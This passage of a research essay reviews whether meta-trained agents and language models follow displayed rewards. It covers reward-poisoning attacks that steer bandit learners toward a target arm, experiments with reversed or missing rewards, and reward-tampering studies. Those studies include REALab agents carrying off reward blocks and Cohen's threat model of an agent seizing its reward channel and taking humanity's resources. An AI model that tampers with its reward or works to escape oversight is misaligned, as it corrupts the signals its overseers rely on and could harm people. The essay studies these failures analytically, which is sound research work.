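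But it doesn't follow that the agent wants payouts. As with ordinary DPT, labelling the same records with the worst arm would reverse the agent's choices, and it would then use its skill at spotting false rewards to earn as little as possible. The corrected posterior is the agent's inference about the task, and the oracle's labels determine how it acts on that inference. "Choose the action that the oracle would have named" describes AT-DPT's goal at least as well as "get high payouts".

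It also depends on an oracle, which limits its practical use because somebody has to know the truly best action in every training task. When the second-best arm replaced the correct label 30% of the time, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2, and regret on clean rewards rose from 13.0 to 25.9. Lee and colleagues showed that a separately trained agent can supply the labels for DPT, but Sasnauskas and colleagues warn that this might not work under attack.

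The same robustness would be a fault if the strange rewards were real. If arm A really gave a reward of −1.32 on 40% of pulls and arm B really gave 2.42 on 40%, the record would look exactly like the one under attack. AT-DPT would presumably stay with A and lose 1.2 points per pull. For the same reason, it could disregard a genuine correction delivered through the reward.

### Attacks that choose the agent's action

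Sasnauskas and colleagues consider only attacks that lower performance. Their attackers don't try to make the agent do any particular thing, so high regret alone doesn't show that the agent chose the actions the false rewards favored. The false rewards might just have made its choices erratic.

In one Darkroom2 case, the agent seemed confused. Midway through a training run, an attacker added 1 to the reward at the better goal, so the agent saw a 3 there. The agent settled in a place with low reward, apparently because no 3 had ever appeared in its pretraining, whereas an agent that wanted displayed reward should have stayed at the goal. After another round of training, it ignored the extra point. So this agent had a learned habit of responding to familiar reward values, but it had not learned the general rule that more reward is better.

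An attacker can use false rewards to make a conventional bandit algorithm choose a specific action. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker that can alter any reward and wants the learner to pull a target arm that isn't the best. The attacker leaves the target's rewards unchanged but lowers the reward from any other arm enough to make that arm look worse than the target. If two arms have true average rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, subtracting 0.6 from every reward of the better arm makes the learner settle on the worse one.

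As the attack succeeds, the attacker has to falsify rewards less often, because the learner rarely pulls the arms whose rewards need changing. Jun and colleagues prove that against UCB and epsilon-greedy (a simple method that usually picks the arm with the best average), the total change to the rewards need grow only logarithmically with the number of pulls. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a far larger total change, since the attacker would have to alter the reward on almost every pull. The attacker doesn't need to know the arms' real averages in advance. An engineer who inspected the record afterwards would find nearly all the rewards unaltered.

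*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends this to any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average regret per pull shrinks to zero. Somebody who controls the rewards can therefore steer any algorithm that is guaranteed to learn well from whatever rewards it receives. DPT's guarantees assume that the task resembles those in outer training, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover a DPT whose rewards are under attack. Trying to force DPT and AT-DPT to pull a chosen arm would test reward-following more directly than measuring regret does.

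### Giving the agent a way to check

AT-DPT can discount false rewards because its training supplied assumptions about them, such as how often they occur and how large they tend to be. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem has no solution without such assumptions, and their remedy was to give the agent richer data about the reward channel. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) builds on their proof.

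Nik Khah tested whether language models can use such data. In his game, one of two options pays 1 point and the other pays 0, and a source reports the result of each round. The first four reports are accurate. After that, the payoffs may swap, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both, or neither. A swap with an honest source produces the same reports as no swap with a lying source. He then added a verified record of one round's real result, which shows whether the source is honest.

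He asked three open models, now about two years old, to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. They recognised a lying source 93% to 100% of the time but were much worse at recognising an honest one. Even when nothing had changed and the record agreed with the report, Qwen2.5-72B called the source a liar 38% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 26% of the time. The Qwen result is more reliable because the model answered perfectly when the prompt stated the answer, so it was not simply failing to read the question. Accuracy on honest sources also depended on irrelevant details. For the Qwen models, it varied with which round the record covered, and for Llama, mainly with which letter stood for "honest".

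A second question tested whether the models would act on their judgment of the source. The game introduced two new options, and the source reported that one gave a reward and the other didn't. If the source was lying, the right choice was the option it reported as worthless. On histories where the two Qwen models had correctly identified the source as a liar, they still followed its report more than 80% of the time. Llama chose the option reported as worthless more often, but in fewer than half of cases.

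Nik Khah asked the two questions in separate prompts, so the models didn't see their own verdict when they chose. A model that could reason in writing might well connect the two. Even so, these language models could identify the false reports and mostly followed them anyway, whereas AT-DPT's choices allow for false rewards even though it never has to report which ones are false.

Other experiments suggest that false feedback influences language models more in some settings than in others. *COBALT* (2026) finds that even recent models change correct programs to satisfy incorrect test results, and that training on such results only partly fixes this. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) find that flipping the rewards in the context barely changes how much language models improve.

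## Language models given true, false and missing rewards

An experimenter can put an ordinary language model in the position of a meta-trained agent by writing the model's past attempts and their rewards into its prompt. The model answers, a program or another model scores the answer, and the next prompt includes the answer and its score.

In one example from *Reward Is Enough*, the model must combine 4, 9, 10 and 13 to make 24. Its prompt shows an earlier attempt. The first step, 10 − 4 = 6, has a reward of 3. The next step, 13 − 6 = 7, has a reward of 0 because no operation on the remaining 7 and 9 gives 24. The model then tries again.

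Unlike a bandit agent, the model has a lot of information about the task before it sees any reward. It can work out by arithmetic that 7 and 9 are a dead end. The displayed reward is therefore often not its only evidence, so removing the reward won't necessarily reduce performance to chance. A language model that keeps solving puzzles without reward might have a standing goal of solving them, or it might just be continuing the pattern in its prompt.

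### Three experiments with conflicting results

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) used five classification tasks. In one, the model reads a bank customer's question and must name its topic, which is one of 77 labels that the prompt doesn't list. The model then receives feedback in words on whether its label was correct. Each new prompt contains a different question, so past attempts help only if the model can apply them to other questions.

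They mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on streams of 5,000 or 10,000 questions, and measured accuracy on 500 separate ones. The baseline was zero-shot accuracy, meaning accuracy with no past attempts in the prompt. They built the prompts in three ways:

- Naive keeps every past attempt that fits.
- Naive+ keeps only the correct attempts.
- Stochastic also keeps only the correct attempts, but includes each one with a probability of 10%. The prompt therefore keeps changing, which makes the model's answers more varied.

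With the Stochastic method, Qwen2.5 7B went from 6.2% to 72.2% on the banking questions. Monea and colleagues report negligible gains over zero-shot performance when they removed or inverted the rewards, and conclude that the reward drives the learning.

*Reward Is Enough* had models retry the same task. GPT-4.1 worked on 100 number puzzles and 100 creative writing tasks, and GPT-4.1 mini worked on 30 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. All earlier attempts stayed in the prompt as far as space allowed. In the main version, the prompt alternated between instructions to give a completely different answer and instructions to get a higher reward. After 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 had solved 90% of the puzzles at least once. Sampling independent answers and keeping the best one solved 49%, and two methods based on written self-criticism solved 44% and 47%. Performance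 dropped without the reward.

Kwon and colleagues also had a model retry the same tasks, but found the reward made little difference. They tested Qwen-3.5-9B on 40 tasks from ScienceWorld and 40 from each of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. The model made 10 attempts at each ScienceWorld task and 50 at each programming task. The ScienceWorld prompts contained every past attempt, while the programming prompts contained up to ten, drawn at random. They compared the average reward at each attempt with that of the same model answering without any record of past attempts.

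The researchers compared true rewards with reversed rewards, random rewards and no rewards. All four versions beat the baseline, and their curves were close together, though reversed rewards did slightly worse than true ones on programming. At the final attempt, true rewards beat missing ones by 1.4 percentage points on MBPP+ and 3.7 on HumanEval+. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for HumanEval+ reaches 13 points, so the reward could still have a useful effect there.

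In these runs, the four versions gradually accumulate different attempts. To avoid this, Kwon and colleagues also ran a test with fixed prompts. They sampled five attempts in advance and changed only the rewards shown beside them. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, giving 360 model-problem pairs. They classed 14 pairs as reward-sensitive and 133 as improving regardless of the reward. The other 213 didn't improve on the baseline.

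### Imitating past attempts

The explanation that Kwon and colleagues favour is imitation. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, and a list of attempts is a pattern whether or not it includes rewards. To test this, they put ten attempts in the prompt and measured how much more likely the model became to write a particular one, $\tau$, because it was there:

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q, M) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\})$$

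Here $q$ is the task with its instructions, $M$ is the set of attempts in the prompt, and the log-probabilities are averaged over tokens (words or pieces of words). They also generated 500 programs for each condition and counted how many matched the attempt. The table shows results for the attempts with the lowest and highest true rewards.

| Prompt | $\Delta$, worst attempt | $\Delta$, best attempt | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
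|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | n/a | n/a | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Reward of this attempt reversed | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Adding a reward moves every number in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, but only slightly. The largest change is 0.058, from 0.416 to 0.474, which is 14% of the effect of showing the worst attempt. Kwon and colleagues use this figure to argue that the reward has a minor influence.

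The 14% depends on the choice of comparison. For the worst attempt, the gap between a true and a reversed reward is 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing that attempt. For the best attempt, the repetition rates suggest that the reward matters more than seeing the attempt. Showing it without a reward raised its repetition rate by 0.7 percentage points, and adding the true reward raised the rate by another 1.2. These rates are too small to support a strong conclusion, especially since the main text and the appendix give different values for the reversed condition (1.6% and 2.4% for the best attempt).

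The evidence for imitation is stronger when we count matches to any of the ten attempts. The model produced a matching program 16.3% of the time when it had not seen the attempts and 34.3% of the time when it saw them without rewards. The rate was still about 27% when every attempt had a reward of 0, and about 30% when the attempts had their true rewards and the model was told to try something different. An attempt's position also mattered more than its reward. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list made the model repeat it 13.2% of the time, up from 3.0%.

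The attempts didn't have to be working programs. Kwon and colleagues shuffled the lines of the programs, spliced in lines from other attempts, or inserted a random token that caused a syntax error. On MBPP, the average reward was between 0.242 and 0.251 with these damaged programs in the prompt and 0.245 with the intact ones. It fell to 0.122 when the prompt contained attempts at a different problem.

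Copying alone can't explain why performance improved, because a model that copied its past attempts at random would only match their average score. The model may instead favour answers that recur in the list. Suppose it gets a problem right 60% of the time and then gives the majority answer from five attempts. If all its wrong answers agree, it will be right 68% of the time without seeing any rewards. On a problem that it gets right only 40% of the time, the same method would reduce its success to 32%. This would fit Kwon and colleagues' suggestion that what the model could already do limits the gains, but they didn't test it.

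A standing goal of writing correct programs could also make a model ignore false rewards. But such a model should still prefer good attempts to bad ones when it sees no rewards, if it can tell them apart. In the table, showing attempts without rewards increased repetition of the worst attempt more than that of the best, which fits imitation better than such a goal.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, report apparently contrary evidence. They showed five open models eight earlier outputs with their scores and measured how the probability of each output changed. On a reading benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, the rank correlation between score and change in probability ranged from 0.49 to 0.74. When they shuffled the scores, the correlation was about zero. They conclude that the displayed scores cause the effect.

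That conclusion follows if the correlation after shuffling uses the original scores. If it uses the shuffled ones, a model that followed the displayed scores should still show a strong correlation, and a value near zero would count against the claim. Position could also matter. Kaneko and Baldwin list the outputs in ascending order of score, so the best output comes last, where Kwon and colleagues saw the most repetition.

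The two findings are compatible even if the displayed scores cause the effect. A rank correlation measures how consistently higher scores go with larger increases, not how large the increases are. A reward could reliably push probabilities in the right direction and still hardly change the model's performance.

### Why the results differ

The ablations by Monea and colleagues look less contradictory in detail than in summary. The table gives the final accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with the Stochastic method on the banking questions and on CLINC150, a set of general requests with 150 labels.

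| Past attempts in the prompt | Banking questions | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Correct ones only | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| All, with true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All, with 10% of feedback inverted | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| All, without feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All, with inverted feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Incorrect ones only | 21.4% | 20.8% |

Prompts that contain only correct attempts give the best results. All the feedback in those prompts is favourable, so the model can imitate the examples without using the feedback. The reward still matters because the experimenter's program uses it to choose the examples. Kwon and colleagues found something similar on their programming tasks, where prompts filled with the highest-scoring attempts worked better than those filled with the lowest-scoring ones.

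To tell whether the model itself uses the feedback, we have to compare the rows that include all attempts. True feedback clearly helps, but the runs with missing or inverted feedback still made 38% to 60% of the gain from true feedback, which isn't negligible. On CLINC150, inverted feedback even did better than none. "Negligible" does fit the Naive method, where accuracy on the banking questions fell from 15.6% to 3.4% without feedback. But that method reached only 18.4% with true feedback, so there was little learning to lose when feedback was removed.

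Prior knowledge probably explains more of the disagreement. Monea and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless ones, such as "label" followed by a number, so that the model couldn't guess a label from the wording of the question. Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 still rose from 0.8% to 27.6% when the prompt kept only correct attempts. Without any reward signal, accuracy did not improve over zero-shot performance. A past guess at a meaningless label carries almost no information unless the model knows whether it was right, but a past attempt at a program contains much that is useful whatever its score. The reward could therefore add much less in the programming tasks of Kwon and colleagues.

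*Reward Is Enough* also includes a test designed to rule out prior knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini had to write the abstracts of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended, given only their titles. The reward was ROUGE recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that appears in the model's version. Taking the best of 1,024 independent samples gave 0.44, and the methods based on self-criticism gave 0.45 and 0.46. With the rewards in its prompt, the model reached 0.59 after 200 attempts. This suggests the model used the reward to find wording it would not otherwise have produced. But longer abstracts tend to have higher recall, so part of the gain may come from learning to write more. A run with shuffled rewards would show how much of the gain depends on the scores.

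The form of the reward may matter too. Monea and colleagues gave feedback in words, while Kwon and colleagues used numbers in their main experiments. When they replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with four grades from "failure" to "success", true rewards worked about as well as before, but reversed ones did more harm. Language models have presumably read far more text in which people act on the word "failure" than text in which they act on a return of 12.

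### What the scores and categories measure

The main ablation results in *Reward Is Enough* use the best score so far, which can't fall and favours variety. A model that always solved the same 10% of puzzles and never the rest would average 10% per attempt, as would a model with a 10% chance on every puzzle at every attempt. After 50 attempts, the first would still have solved 10% of the puzzles, while the second would have solved 99.5% without learning anything. If seeing rewards made a model's answers more varied, its best-so-far curve would rise even if its typical answer got no better. The appendix also plots the score of each attempt, which is closer to the measure Kwon and colleagues used.

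The missing-reward conditions also change more than the reward. *Reward Is Enough* singles out one version as significantly worse than the full method. That version omitted the reward, but it also told the model at every attempt to give a completely different answer. This instruction could reduce performance by itself, because it stops the model from refining a good attempt. Setting all the rewards to zero is a cleaner comparison, but in the number puzzles a reward of 0 means that 24 can't be reached. A zero next to a correct step is false information, as it was for the small agent standing on its hidden goal cell.

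On the puzzles and writing tasks, GPT-4.1 generated its own rewards in response to a separate prompt. These rewards contain no outside information about the right answer, so any benefit comes from the model seeing its own judgment while it writes. These tasks are therefore a poor test of whether a model will follow a reward that contradicts its judgment.

The count of 14 reward-sensitive pairs out of 360 also needs care, because Kwon and colleagues call a pair reward-sensitive only if true rewards beat the baseline, random rewards and reversed rewards. If true rewards tie with random or reversed ones, the pair counts as reward-agnostic. Ties are likely on programming problems, since a model that passes every test in all conditions scores 1 each time.

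Of the 147 pairs that improved on the baseline, true rewards came out ahead of both false versions in 14. If the rewards had no effect, and scores varied only by chance and never tied, we would expect this in at least a third of the pairs, or about 49. Ties must therefore have been common, unless true rewards often did worse than false ones, so we can't tell from the low count how large the effect of the reward is.

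When Kwon and colleagues applied the same categories to the runs with accumulating attempts, half of the improvements on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive. Chance alone could produce a share between a third and a half, so this higher figure is weak evidence too, including for the idea that the reward matters more when it can influence which attempts the model makes next. The average scores and the repetition test are more informative than either count.

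Attention patterns inside a model also provide evidence that models process the reward. *Reward Is Enough* assigned rewards of 1 or 10 at random to past attempts in Qwen3-32B's prompt and examined 2,048 attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the prompt influence the next word. In 597 heads, attention to an attempt was significantly correlated with its reward, while about 102 such heads would be expected by chance. Of the 597, 249 attended more to high-reward attempts and 348 to low-reward ones. Because the rewards were random, the quality of the attempts can't explain the correlations. But the finding is about attention, and a model can attend to a number without changing its answer much.

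Together, these experiments suggest that untrained language models respond to the displayed reward weakly but in the expected direction. The reward matters most when the past attempts alone would tell them little. The models follow reward in a limited way, treating past attempts partly as evidence and partly as text to copy.

### Language agents trained across attempts

Kwon and colleagues explicitly leave out models trained for in-context reinforcement learning. The closest language-model equivalent of an RL² agent discussed here is LaMer, from *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. Its outer training gives Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at a task and maximises

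$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{2} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,n} \sum_t \gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,t}\, r_t^{(n)}\right]$$

where $n$ numbers the attempts, $r_t^{(n)}$ is the reward at step $t$ of attempt $n$, and $\gamma_{\text{step}}$ discounts rewards within an attempt. With the default $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ of 0.6, a reward in the second attempt counts 60% as much as the same reward in the first. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, then starts the same task again with its past attempts and reflections in the prompt. Outer training also reinforces the reflections, using the reward from the attempt that follows.

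The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts, alongside the results of the strongest agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

| Task | Agent | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| | Ordinary training | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
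| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| | Ordinary training | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| | Ordinary training | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |

LaMer gains much more from further attempts, but this gain is also measured by the best result so far. If all Minesweeper boards were equally hard, three independent attempts with a 44.1% chance each would solve 82.5% of them, more than LaMer does. Real boards differ in difficulty, so 82.5% isn't a realistic target, but the calculation shows that the improvement alone doesn't prove that the agent learns from feedback. LaMer's attempts are also more varied than those of the ordinarily trained agent, and variety alone would produce some of the gain.

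Better evidence comes from changing what the agent remembers. Separately trained versions kept only the past attempts, only the reflections, or both. With past attempts only, the agent solved 34.8% of Sokoban tasks and 69.5% of Minesweeper tasks within three attempts; with reflections only, 56.4% and 80.5%; and with both, 55.9% and 74.4%. So the agent does use its record, and it does best with reflections alone. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* suggests that reflections give shorter and more focused guidance. Another possible explanation is that the model copies its failed attempts when it can see them. When Kwon and colleagues replaced raw attempts with written reflections, their untrained model repeated past programs only about 12% of the time, less often than with no record at all.

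The main ablations of LaMer vary the memory and the discount factor, but not whether the reward is true. Deleting the reward from the agent's prompt wouldn't hide the outcome, because a trial ends as soon as the agent succeeds. An agent on its second attempt can therefore infer that the first one failed.

The weak effect of reward in untrained models may not hold for agents like LaMer. LaMer's outer training discourages an agent from repeating a failed attempt, since the repeat usually earns nothing, while prompting alone does not. This training could therefore produce much stronger reward-following, but it teaches an agent to rely on the displayed reward only where the reward adds information. For example, an agent that can see a box stuck in a corner can tell that it has failed without being shown a reward of zero. By the same reasoning, a language agent trained on bandits described in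 text would probably depend on its rewards as heavily as the recurrent bandit agents of Wang and colleagues.

The same problems of interpretation apply here, because these agents start out as ordinary language models and may keep some tendency to imitate. In a better test, an agent like LaMer would get a fixed number of attempts during training, whether or not it succeeded. After training, the experimenter would label some failed Sokoban attempts as successes and some successful ones as failures. An agent that follows the displayed reward would repeat the failed plan and abandon the successful one, while an agent with a standing goal of getting the boxes into place would do the opposite. The experimenter would also need to show the same attempts without rewards to control for imitation, since an agent that merely copies would repeat both plans.

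## Would an agent that follows reward tamper with it?

When an agent's behaviour depends on a number in its input, changing the number may look better to the agent than doing the task. The experiments on meta-trained agents described so far can't show whether an agent would do this, because none of those agents had an action that changed the number it was shown. An experimenter or an attacker falsified the rewards instead. The results show that false rewards can mislead these agents, but not that the agents would seek false rewards.

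### A bandit with a switch

Suppose a two-armed bandit lasts ten steps and the agent already knows which arm is better. The better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the other does so with probability 0.2. A third action, the switch, gives no reward but sets every later displayed reward to 1, whatever the agent does.

An agent that never touches the switch averages 8 by either count. An agent that uses it on the first step sees one 0 and nine 1s, for a displayed total of 9. Its scored total averages at most $9 \times 0.8 = 7.2$, and it gets that much only if it continues to pull the better arm, though both arms now display 1. Using the switch at step $k$ gives an average displayed total of

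$$0.8(k-1) + (10-k) = 9.2 - 0.2k$$

| When the agent uses the switch | Displayed total | Highest average scored total |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 8 |
| Step 1 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Step 5 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Step 6 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Step 10 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The switch uses up one step, and each later step adds only 0.2 to the displayed reward. With $n$ steps left and a best arm that gives an average reward of $p$, tampering raises the displayed total only if $n - 1 > pn$, or $n > 1/(1-p)$. That is more than 5 steps when $p$ is 0.8 and more than 20 when $p$ is 0.95. An agent gains less from tampering if it already does the task well, and here it gains nothing if it looks only a few steps ahead.

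Whether outer training teaches an agent to use the switch depends on which total the training scores. If it scores the displayed total, using the switch earns 9 instead of 8, so training reinforces tampering. If it scores real payouts, using the switch earns only 7.2, so training discourages it. In RL², the training algorithm and the agent's input receive copies of the same reward. A switch that falsifies the reward before it is copied also corrupts the training score, while one that falsifies only the agent's copy leaves the training score accurate.

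The imitation methods reproduce the behaviour of whatever they copy. If the learner behind an Algorithm Distillation dataset discovered the switch while trying to increase the displayed reward, the transformer would learn to discover it too. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer would use the switch if its oracle labelled that as the best action. An oracle that ranks actions by their real payouts would not label it that way.

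### Which routes lead from an action to the reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what can affect what, to study the incentive for reward tampering. In their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase the reward it observes. Influencing a variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if a chain of arrows runs from one of the agent's actions, through that variable, to its reward. Such a chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

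Their running example is a gridworld in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The people in charge want diamonds. The agent observes the reward

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal})$$

Each of the two $\theta$ values has its own tile in the grid and flips between −1 and 1 when the agent stands on that tile. At the start the values wrongly reward rocks, but they change to the intended values if the agent visits a tile that represents the user. An agent that maximises observed reward does best by setting both values to 1 and collecting everything.

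Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering, which also includes overriding the function's output, as the bandit's switch does. An agent can instead leave the reward function alone and feed it false information. In another version of the gridworld, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent sees in the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent sees four tiles at a time, so it gets the most reward by covering all four with fakes and walking to the goal.

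Several designs aim to prevent the first kind of tampering by changing what the agent maximises. A standard agent at time $k$ plans for $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in place at time $t$. The agent can instead plan for $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, which uses the present reward function to evaluate all future states, so it gains nothing directly from replacing the function later.

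| What the agent maximises | Best behaviour in the gridworld |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will observe | Sets both values to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward by its present function, allowing for how later changes would alter its own actions | Avoids the user and the $\theta$ tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Reward by its present function, planning as if that function will stay in place | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
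| The intended reward, which it infers from information the user provides | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| The reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that this function would reward diamonds, and optimises it |

A designer can guard against false inputs by calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has just taped a diamond to its own lens has reason to know that no diamond is there. This approach works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and if some observations reveal real progress on the task. Alternatively, a reward function that sees the agent's whole history could reward only one exact sequence of moves (up, right, stop, in the example). This solution is mainly theoretical, because a designer who knew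 the right sequence could just program it.

These guarantees also depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook, such as that changing the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. An agent that could win others' trust by visibly altering its reward function would have a reason to do so.

This analysis distinguishes the two agents that pull the same arms in an ordinary bandit, one pursuing displayed reward and the other using it as evidence of payouts. Falsifying the display directly serves the first agent's goal. For the second, the display affects payouts only through the agent's own later choices, and Everitt and colleagues show that an agent's only reason to influence such a variable is to make it more informative. If this agent understood the switch, it would leave it alone, and if it didn't yet know which arm was better, it would have a reason to protect the display.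 Both agents would follow a display that somebody had secretly reversed, but only the first has a reason to falsify it, so reward-following behaviour doesn't predict tampering.

Their results concern the objective that designers give an agent. They don't address whether training might produce a network with a different objective, which is the main uncertainty about meta-trained agents.

### Rewards that the agent can pick up and carry

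Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe a simulated 3D world in which agents can physically disturb their rewards. Its formal counterpart is the Corrupt Feedback MDP. At each step the agent takes an action and may also send a query $K_t$, such as a question about a possible action. The reply passes through two functions:

$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t), \qquad \tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

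Here $D$ is the true feedback, which may be a reward, a demonstration or advice. The agent receives only $\tilde{D}$, the version that the corruption function $c$ outputs. Because $c$ depends on the state of the world, the agent's actions can affect it. The experimenters judge the agent by a true reward that it never observes directly, and the agent can widen the gap between that reward and the one it receives.

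REALab stores each number as the difference between two blocks' positions along one axis. If the agent moves one block, the reading is wrong until the system writes a new value. If it moves the other, every later reading is wrong too. In the test task, small apples give a reward of 1. The agent can also stand on a sensor to unlock a room with a large apple, which gives 10 and ends the episode.

Kumar and colleagues summarise how three agents behaved in a companion study led by Jonathan Uesato. An agent that learned from the stored reward ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks to carry them away, because moving the blocks changed the reading by far more than any apple did. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrated actions collected apples and left the blocks alone, though it earned somewhat less than its demonstrator. The third agent chose each action to get the highest immediate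 rating from an adviser. It collected apples while it was far from the blocks, but picked up the blocks when it came close enough to change the reading immediately.

The reward-trained agent behaved as the bandit calculation predicts when outer training scores the displayed total. The adviser-trained agent's behaviour shows that looking only a few steps ahead does not always prevent tampering. A short horizon prevents it in the bandit because the switch uses up a step before it increases reward, but offers no protection when tampering increases reward immediately.

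All of these agents could disturb their feedback during training, so the results show what training on a corruptible signal reinforces. They are only indirect evidence of what an agent would do if it first encountered such a signal after it had stopped learning. Kumar and colleagues also have no principled way to distinguish deliberate tampering from clumsiness. They can measure the difference between the value written to the blocks and the value read from them, but an agent that accidentally bumps into a block also creates a difference. They recommend comparing each agent's corruption and performance with a baseline's.

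They expect tampering to become more likely as agents become more capable, and when the task requires contact with whatever produces the feedback. An agent whose job is to talk to its supervisor influences the source of its reward with every sentence, which an agent that stacks boxes can easily avoid. The risk also depends on how much a single action can do, since an agent that issues instructions to other software could start a long process of tampering with one choice.

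### The number and what it stands for

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that tampering remains a problem even when people choose the agent's rewards perfectly. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent has to work out what the reward was for. It may conclude that the goal is to get the reward sent, and no observation can refute this.

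In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will then be the number on the paper, which in Cohen's view falsifies the box hypothesis. Under the camera hypothesis, the best plan is to take control of the camera and make sure nobody ever interferes.

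The argument rests on six assumptions, which in simplified form are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out overwhelmingly biased towards the box hypothesis.
4. Experiments cost little compared with what the agent could gain.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some plan would secure control of the reward.
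6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

If all six assumptions hold, Cohen expects a long-term planner to use all available resources to protect its reward, including the energy people need to grow food. He doesn't expect this of a chess program. "Reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games, so the third assumption fails.

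The interviewers raise Turner's claim that reward is not the optimisation target. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can succeed only by learning from the score what each game requires, so it must treat some observation as information about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation. This agent is in effect meta-trained, and Turner's original argument fits such agents poorly. Cohen adds that an agent is unlikely to get far more reward than any person could unless it is trying to.

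However, the video-game agent only has to use its score. Suppose the box shows 0.3 and the agent holds up a paper with a 1 on it. If the agent wants the number it receives, it has found a way to get 1. But if it uses the number as evidence about the world, it can attribute the 1 to the paper and has no new reason to change its aim. The experiment shows what determines the signal, but not which of these aims the agent has. That depends on its training, and in Cohen's scheme it comes under the third assumption.

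Cohen accepts that a strong enough bias would block the argument, but he doubts that examples alone will create one. If people covered the camera during training and pressed a button to mark those readings as false, the agent could adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. He thinks it is worth investigating whether such measures could make the camera hypothesis complicated enough for an agent to disregard. The adversarially trained Decision-Pretrained Transformer offers some hope, although it learned to discount only familiar kinds of false reward.

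The interviewers also raise the comparison with human evolution, which Turner had used too. Cohen answers that evolution is slow, and hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example, and that it responds only to what has happened. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in situations that have never occurred. This weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that training will produce agents that want reward.

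Cohen and colleagues also discuss remedies such as short planning horizons, imitation, and risk aversion, along with the problems with each. In the interview, Cohen describes a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst result any of its plausible models predicts, so it has little reason to try anything unprecedented. He also warns that an agent that cares only about the next hour might still gain by breaking the clock.

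Cohen doubts that his argument applies to agents too weak to take over. People would switch off an agent that tampered on a small scale, so a long-term planner would see little value in small-scale tampering. The REALab agent could carry off its blocks openly because nobody would respond. On this view, if a capable agent doesn't tamper under supervision, that is weak evidence that it never would.

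### An agent that has never met a switch

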